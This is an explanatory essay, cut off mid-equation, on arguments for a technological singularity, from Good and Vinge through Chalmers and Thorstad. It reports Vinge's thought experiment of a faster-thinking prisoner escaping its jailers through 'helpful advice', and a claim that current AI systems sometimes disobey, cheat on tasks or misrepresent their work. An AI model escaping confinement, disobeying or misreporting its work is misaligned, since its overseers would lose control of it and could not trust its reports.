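# Arguments for a technological singularity and what they predict about superintelligence

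## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds smarter than any human take over the work of making progress, so the models people now use to think about the future stop working. In most versions the new minds are computers, though some writers also count human brains joined to machines. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. People have argued ever since about whether such a point will come, how quickly the world would change if it did, and whether anyone can reliably predict anything about what would follow. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

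### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue. Ulam summarized the conversation without quoting it, so it is unclear how much of the wording was von Neumann's.

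Ulam and von Neumann would both have known the mathematical term "essential singularity". It means a point near which a function comes close to every possible value, so its nearby values don't indicate a value at the point itself. A page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann used his huge knowledge of history to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Analytic continuation breaks down at a singularity, though Ulam does not connect the two phrases. He reports that von Neumann was mostly right about the events leading to the Second World War, but wrong about the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it.

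A few years later, Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

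Good also answered a common objection of the time. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people already make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, which would change the economics considerably. The factor of two is a guess. The definition also leaves open whether each generation of machines would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Most of the later technical argument is about that question.

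Vinge combined the two ideas. In a 2001 interview, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and complained that it was already making realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. Vinge (1993) gave the idea a full essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and explained how he differed from his predecessors. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, though a great deal of it, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In his view, Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its worst consequence, that such a machine would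 not be anybody's tool.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which argues from technological trends. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints a sceptical review from the time of the book's release, which identifies Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as the key to the argument. Kurzweil expects computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to keep accelerating until they change what it means to be human. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Unlike Vinge, who attributes the singularity to a new kind of mind, Kurzweil sees humans as partners in it.

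### The mathematical sense and the historical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. A quantity that grows over time can also grow without limit as a particular date approaches, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

A quantity that doubles every ten years becomes enormous, but it never reaches infinity. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into twenty years, and the equation gives infinity in year twenty. Nothing in the world reaches infinity, so a scientist who gets this result usually concludes that the equation no longer describes what it was meant to.

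Vinge took the metaphor from physics rather than from growth curves. The centre of a black hole is a singularity, and it is surrounded by an event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light escapes. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at the centre "our ability to predict the future would break down". The metaphor applies this failure of prediction to history. Its strongest form is the event-horizon claim, that people cannot predict the future at all once smarter-than-human minds exist.

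A technological singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge described it in 1993 as "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve is finite at every date. Conversely, a curve fitted to past growth can go to infinity in a particular year even if no smarter-than-human mind is involved. So neither a proof that growth must stay finite nor a curve that goes to infinity settles whether a technological singularity will happen.

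### Three schools

By 2007, writers were using the word "singularity" for at least three different theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished them in a short essay on the institute's blog, giving a core claim and a strong claim for each (Yudkowsky 2007).

He named the first school accelerating change, with Kurzweil as its chief advocate. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have lived through, which is too little because technological progress speeds up further progress. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a new technology such as AI will arrive.

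The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that once technology improves on human brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be stranger than most science fiction. Human brains have been the most intelligent things around for a hundred thousand years and have produced all our progress. Advocates of the strong claim say that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is "absolutely unpredictable", because you would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind to know what it will do. They illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move next, you would have to play as well as it does.

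Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers make still smarter designers. In the strong version, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and superintelligence would appear before physical limits stop the process.

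The core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, technology may improve on the brain sooner than intuition suggests. If brains have been the source of all progress so far, improving on them would change the cause of progress as well as its products. And if the improved minds can improve minds again, there is reason to expect the strangeness the event-horizon school describes. These claims are compatible because none of them includes a date, a specific growth curve or the claim that prediction is hopeless.

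The strong versions of these claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should stop following Moore's law once the minds doing the research think at electronic speed. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other, because the second predicts that superintelligence will improve rapidly until it reaches physical limits, while the first rules out predictions about what happens past the horizon.

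His division classifies arguments better than it classifies people. It places Vinge under the event horizon, but he based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and also described machines creating still more intelligent machines. These arguments are consistent as long as the hardware trend is applied only until the new minds arrive. Vinge used the trend to estimate when that would happen, the cycle of machines creating smarter machines to explain how fast change would be, and the event horizon to cover everything afterwards.

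Usage has since shifted. On LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, "singularity" mostly means the intelligence explosion. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, researchers who work on keeping AI systems to human intentions now rarely use the word. They often talk instead about a "takeoff", the transition from human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years to decades. "Hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" overlap but aren't synonyms, because a hard takeoff could come from ordinary improvements by human engineers, and an intelligence explosion could begin slowly.

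### Bayes' theorem

Whether anyone can predict what happens after a singularity depends partly on how much a person can reasonably conclude from limited evidence. Yudkowsky and the writers associated with him approach this question with Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability.

Suppose one in ten warblers in a wood belongs to a rare species and the rest to a common one. A warbler lands in a bush. Before the birdwatcher looks closely, the probability that it is rare is 10%. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. Then she sees a pale bar on the wing. According to her field guide, 80% of the rare birds and 10% of the common ones have this bar. The evidence is therefore eight times as probable if the bird is rare as it is if the bird is common, so the likelihood ratio is 8.

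It would be a mistake to conclude that the bird is 80% likely to be rare. Take a hundred warblers. Ten are rare, and eight of those have the bar. Ninety are common, and nine of those have it. Of the seventeen barred birds eight are rare, which comes to 47%. Bayes' theorem does the same count as a formula:

P(rare | bar) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio makes them 8 to 9. If the bird then sings a phrase that is three times as common in the rare species, the odds become 24 to 9, so the two clues together raise the probability from 10% to 73%. This last step assumes that within each species the barred birds sing the phrase as often as the others.

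If the bar had been equally common in both species, the ratio would have been 1 and she would have learned nothing from seeing it. Evidence also can't change a prior of exactly 0% or 100%, since no multiplication can shift it. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data. In his 1965 paper, he wrote that a rational person should use both priors and likelihoods in every practical inference, though he said most statisticians still rejected this view. He added that thinking takes time and effort, and that a sensible reasoner allows for this too.

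### Why a 1993 essay is back in dispute

As of December 2026, AI systems do a large and growing share of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic: AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. AI systems also produce major discoveries. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists the release among several announcements made within six days. But Chan and colleagues report that the best systems sometimes disobey instructions,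 cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that they fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can finish. People still choose the research goals and check the results, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

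This is why people are quoting the old texts again. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted Vinge's essay to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok and said that the singularity had begun. He published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had already said the same over the summer. All three help run AI companies, which is a reason for some caution. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that almost every conversation about AI safety in San Francisco now centres on the intelligence explosion that Good described.

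In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that Altman and Musk never define the word. He tries several definitions, including growth beyond human control, a merger of brains with computers and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and finds that the world in 2026 meets none of them. He is plainly right about Good's, which requires a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, because current AI still gets stuck on debugging. Vinge's definition, that greater-than-human intelligence is driving progress, is harder to apply because it is now close to true in parts of mathematics but not in most of working life. Altman's is looser than either. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal, so each new capability can be taken as another sign that the singularity has arrived. To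 judge how strong that evidence is, we would need to know how often the same signs would appear if it had not.

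## What did Vernor Vinge argue?

Vinge made a start on that comparison in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described what people should see if a singularity was on its way and what they should see if it was not, along with his reasons for thinking it was. He wrote the essay as a talk for a symposium that NASA sponsored, and he scattered the argument among jokes, analogies and asides. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

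1. Technology can produce minds more intelligent than any human. There are four routes: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that a person and a machine think as one, and biological improvements to the brain.
2. Most of these routes depend on computer hardware, which has improved along a steady curve for decades. On that trend, the new minds will arrive between 2005 and 2030.
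3. Once such minds drive progress, it will be much faster, and they will create still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals.
4. Nobody can prevent this, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it.
5. The new world will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

Vinge concluded that people would have to throw away their models of the world, probably by 2030. He argued for some of the steps leading to this conclusion and only illustrated others.

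### How much support each step has

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) still called the range of projects one of the strongest arguments for a singularity. But having several routes improves the odds only if they can fail separately. Four routes with a 30% chance each would give a 76% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but only a 30% chance if they all succeeded or failed together. Vinge said in 1993 that the first three depend largely on hardware, and a comment added to a 2013 reprint of the essay says that the biological route does too, indirectly. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore hurt all four.

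The argument also depends on a step from a mind as good as ours to a better one. Vinge covered this step in one sentence, writing that if people can build the first, there is "little doubt" that they can build the second shortly afterwards.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might well be easier to reach by enhancing people than by building a machine from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He called this approach intelligence amplification. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he proposed allowing teams of humans and computers to enter chess tournaments. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might reach superhuman intelligence first. He had hoped amplification would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, because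 an amplified human would still have the aggression that evolved over millions of years, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

The hardware step in Vinge's argument has the most evidence behind it. Anyone could check the trend in computer hardware, but it was hard to know how much computing power would match the human brain. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

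Vinge reported on a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines had held in August 1992. A minority of the participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, so that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years and closing a ten-billionfold gap about 66, so machines would match the brain in about 2012 or 2058, depending on how much a neuron computes. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, which would delay the new minds until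 hardware was well past the brain.

Vinge based his case for a speed-up on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by building it and seeing whether it survives, so the world "acts as its own simulator". People can run the test in their heads and can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations faster still. The analogy explains well why humans outpaced evolution, but it offers only one earlier case as evidence for the next speed-up, and it doesn't show how much faster simulations would accelerate progress.

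Vinge argued that if a singularity can happen, it will, because nobody can prevent it, though he allowed that it might be impossible. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". That is plausible where rivals exist and can't check on one another. But he didn't consider whether rivals might agree on limits and verify them, so his argument better supports the claim that a singularity would be hard to prevent than the claim that it is inevitable.

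Vinge supported the last step only with illustration. He wrote "I have only analogies to point to" about what happens a month or two after the event, and the analogy he gave was the rise of humankind.

### Strong and weak superhumanity

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming, but thought people could confine them, physically or with built-in rules, and use their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a person locked at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Over several of those years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able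 than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one.

The prisoner in this example thinks faster than the jailers but is no cleverer, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is more than a faster human-like mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. To show why this difference matters, he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of dog life would take less than nine hours. Vinge clearly thought this wouldn't add up to any human insight, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

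Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is a problem for his own argument. His analogy with simulation is about speed, so at most it shows that weak superhumanity, meaning a faster human mind, would make progress faster. His claim that our models will fail requires strong superhumanity, meaning a mind that is better than ours and not only faster. Vinge said that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind, which he pictured as minds able to merge and divide. But if a fast dog can't work out how to become a human, it isn't obvious that a fast human can work out how to become something better, and he didn't explain how that would happen.

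### Where the "opaque wall" came from

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". As a science-fiction writer, he had run into it early himself. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human whose intelligence was raised in the same way. *Vinge's Law*, an article on LessWrong, quotes his account of trying to write something like it. John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

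For fiction writers, the practical lesson was to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Vinge also drew a broader lesson from his own attempt to extrapolate technology in the ordinary way, which had left him "precipitated over an abyss". He concluded that history would reach a similar abyss once people built minds greater than their own. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could have.

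Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes him as saying that the world after the singularity would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He first tried to put this idea in print in a 1983 *Omni* piece of about 900 words. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, he said the idea had constrained his fiction almost from the beginning. He wanted to write scientifically realistic stories about interstellar empires, but such empires now seemed likely to belong to a time after humans. He got around this by having a disaster knock civilisation back, or by setting the story in a part of the galaxy where superhuman minds can't exist.

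Campbell was probably right that no novelist can convincingly supply the actual thoughts and plans of a superhuman character, whereas a forecaster may only need to know whether the character gets what it wants. Vinge moved from the novelist's problem to the forecaster's without much argument, and his wording became stronger as he did so. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

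### The 1998 discussion

Critics challenged this sentence three years later. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised one that would stay on Vinge's version. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge answered all 13, and the discussion then moved to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology, where anyone could join in for two weeks in September.

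Vinge began his answers by reducing his view to two propositions. One is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress. The other is that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". These propositions omit much of his 1993 argument, including a date, a rate of change and the claim that nobody can prevent the singularity. "Less understandable" is also a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable".

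The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas within the word "singularity": extremely fast change (which he called "Verticality"), superintelligence, and unpredictability. He asked whether a singularity would have happened if the first two came true and the third did not. He thought superintelligence might follow within a few years of adequate hardware, but he expected the physical effects to depend on nanotechnology. Without it, he did not expect anyone to turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. He objected most to unpredictability. Taken literally, it means that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards, so there is no point in trying to make a singularity go well, because nobody can tell what any action will lead to.

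Max More, another philosopher, disputed how fast the change would be and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that weak superhumanity would follow easily, by running the same mind faster. But he saw no reason why strong superhumanity should follow from that. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in their productivity.

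In a brief reply on speed, Vinge called Verticality a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He said he based this mostly on analogy with past progress, and he repeated the sequence from natural selection to human imagination to computer simulation.

This did not satisfy Hanson, who argued in a post to the list on 7 September that timing was now the central issue. Hanson said most thoughtful people would agree that a billion more years of technology could produce superhuman minds and a world we can't picture. Vinge was saying that the same change would probably take a few years, starting within decades. As far as Hanson could tell, the argument for this was that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while the processor, the human brain, ran at the same speed, and that computers had become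 vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. In his invited comment, he added that a faster or smarter workforce makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which gives the economy a single jump in output rather than a permanently higher growth rate.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, responded to the point about computers by suggesting that the world still had too little computing power, compared with all its human brains, for anyone to expect an effect yet. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their usual pace, output would double perhaps every two years. That would be astonishing by historical standards, but he was not sure it was what Vinge had in mind.

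In the middle of the month, Vinge said it was really foolish to bet, then ranked the possibilities. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff through large numbers of small, networked devices. Second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software, although he had earlier written that a singularity would happen if it could. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle transition in which humanity and its machines gradually grow into a single superhuman organism.

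Hanson gave up the next day. "O.K. Uncle", he wrote. Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". As Hanson understood it, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but these were not part of the concept, and Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

That verdict is fair to what Vinge said about speed. He offered an analogy, and he never answered critics who asked what rate of growth it implied. The verdict is less fair to the rest of his argument. His second proposition was that AI will not turn out to be another invention like the steam engine, and plenty of people in 1998 would have disagreed. Vinge also described how things would look if he was wrong, which is unusual for a prophet.

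### Signs for and against

He added to these descriptions over the years:

| | Signs that a singularity is coming | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work until technological unemployment is real. Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster. People in other creative fields run into the science-fiction writer's problem. | Hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work. Signal processing becomes superb, but nothing "wakes up". |
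| 1998 | Engineers describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. The best research groups don't run short of scientists and engineers. Unemployment persists instead of moving between sectors. | Programming remains a deterministic kind of engineering. Large software systems keep failing. |
| 2007 | | Software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for better hardware falls, and Moore's law ends before it reaches any physical barrier. |

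The negative signs follow from one idea, which Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" in his reply to More. The idea is that the best possible performance of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software performance improves by the same fixed amount every two years. Going from a million units of computing power to a trillion only doubles performance. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure a software system's effectiveness. But if it is true, hardware could keep improving for a long time without a superhuman mind ever appearing, so the hardware trend alone can't show whether one will.

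Some of the signs are better evidence than others. The internet would make ideas spread faster whether or not a singularity was coming, so their faster spread is weak evidence for one. Vinge partly admitted this when he joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He also expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press for as long as hardware fell short of the brain, so sceptical headlines in those years would not have counted against his argument. He said that some software disasters would happen with or without a singularity.

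The sign Vinge trusted most was a change in how people build large systems. If they went on specifying every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described the way we describe animals. This is a much better test, because his two scenarios imply different observations. It is also the sign most reminiscent of today's neural networks, which engineers train rather than write. But Vinge called the idea errant speculation, and he did not explain why a biological style of programming should lead beyond human intelligence.

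### What he changed later

Vinge told Blaschke in 2003 that his opinions had not changed substantially, except for the weight he gave to different technologies. This is mostly true of the later talks and articles, but he became more specific about speed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". He thought this was plausible, even likely, and very bad. He imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. This possibility fits poorly with his lists of signs, because if a takeoff can come without warning, the absence of warning signs is little reassurance.

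He gave his reasons in "Signs of the Singularity", an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the singularity*, which reprints part of it, he again cited the rise of humans and added the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The worm shows how fast a finished program can copy itself onto existing machines, but not that a program can become more intelligent at that speed, which was the point in dispute in 1998.

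Vinge's biggest departure from his earlier argument was a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), which assumes the singularity never arrives. It imagines 2040, when old nerds in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is. People have never learned to "do the software", and later generations call the period the Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge then sketched three futures covering tens of thousands of years. In one, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War and perhaps destroy civilisation. In another, a smaller population settles into a long golden age. In the third, civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age. He advised cutting the cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold so that people could found settlements that would survive a disaster on Earth. If the singularity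 did happen, he said, such long-range planning would be impractical almost by definition.

In the same talk he called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", a phrase he also used in 2005 and 2010. This is a weaker forecast than it sounds, because someone who gave catastrophe a 60% chance, a singularity 25% and everything else 15% could agree without expecting a singularity.

Vinge never settled whether anyone can know what comes after the singularity. In 1998 he defended the mild version and said that his intuition still favoured the strong one, though a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him. He told the libertarian magazine Prometheus (1999) that the crux was a mind much smarter than ours, which "gives you the unknowability". In the 2005 talk he used the phrase "less knowable", and in the 2007 talk he said that events afterwards are as unimaginable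 to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

By 2010 Vinge still held to his window of 2005 to 2030. He thought people had learned nothing more about what the world would be like after a singularity, but perhaps something about the approach to it. He now preferred to compare the singularity to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new and complex animals about half a billion years ago, rather than to the rise of humans. He expected many kinds of mind to appear at roughly the same time, and he wondered whether the first to appear would block the rest.

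Vinge made another concession in a 2008 interview with the technology writer David Orban. Orban reports in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge said his claims about the event horizon might be right and still turn out to be "a moot point", because if the transition takes years, people may become smarter along the way and be able to follow it. In that case, the transition would be beyond human understanding only if it happened too fast for anyone to keep up, and Vinge had supported his claim about speed less than any other part of his argument.

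## Would AI that improves AI cause runaway growth?

Hanson never got Vinge to name a rate of growth, but philosophers and economists have since tried to work one out. They started with the step from a machine as intelligent as people to a more intelligent one, which Vinge had covered in one sentence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into numbered premises in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

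1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

So there will be AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop gets in the way.

Chalmers defended the second premise by looking at how people are likely to build AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, as programmers can improve a program, more of the same work should lead to AI+. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve that method in the same way. This difference is one answer to Max More's point that human cognitive scientists have not managed to raise human intelligence.

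The explosion comes from the third premise, which relies on Good's loop of machines designing better machines. But repeating the loop isn't enough to produce an explosion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original, assuming some scale on which that comparison makes sense. If the gains are instead 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the process can continue forever, but no machine will be more than about 21% better than the original. Chalmers rules out this second case with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

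In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that Chalmers offers hardly any evidence for this thesis. Chalmers's main example compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the gap in their design ability was relatively small, yet made "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He also points out that Chalmers has switched from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

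The same gap appears in current work on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that improve themselves and separates the agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes and chooses which to keep. If the improver stays the same, the agents can keep getting better at their tasks, but the system gets no better at making the next agent, so there is no runaway growth.

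Thorstad is right on both points, but they show only that Chalmers failed to support the thesis. Thorstad's reasons for thinking it false are more general.

### Why the gains might shrink

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they won approval for fewer than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines would face it too.

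The semiconductor example also suggests a reply. Moore's law held throughout those years because companies put vastly more people and money into the research. Steady exponential growth can therefore continue while research productivity falls, as long as the research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. If AI does the research, each improvement to the AI adds to that effort, and runaway growth depends on whether the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

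In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks Bostrom read too much into ordinary scenarios when he argued that the difficulty would stay low. For instance, Bostrom expected quick improvements after the first computer emulation of a human brain, but he conceded that they might soon hit diminishing returns.

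Bottlenecks could also limit runaway growth. If a machine does nine-tenths of a job instantly and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Thorstad's examples are mostly physical, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. This is why recent writers concentrate on software. Chan and colleagues consider a loop in which AI improves only the programs and training methods, using chips that already exist. This loop doesn't need new factories, but it still has slow steps, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Still, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

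Thorstad's argument from physical limits is hard to dispute. Chips overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists further limits, including the best that neural networks can do, gaps in the training data, and flaws in the system that starts the process. Growth has to stop somewhere, but we can't tell from these limits whether it would stop just above human ability or far beyond it.

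Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Ord has a good reply for chess and Go, whose ratings use the Elo scale, a logarithm of playing strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Whether progress looks exponential or linear can depend entirely on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for the ability to design AI.

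Finally, Thorstad says that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That's fair, and a single remark about Turing isn't enough. But he also thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which goes too far. His objections give good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't show that it wouldn't speed up first, which depends on numbers.

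### The equation behind the loop

Economists who study innovation have an equation for how fast technology improves. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is the amount of effective research labour, whether people or machines supply it.

The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers join. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is below 1, doubling them adds less than that, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

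(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed research staff, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, for example, the rate halves each time the software becomes twice as good.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more machine researchers, so the labour grows in proportion to the quality, E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the first equation gives

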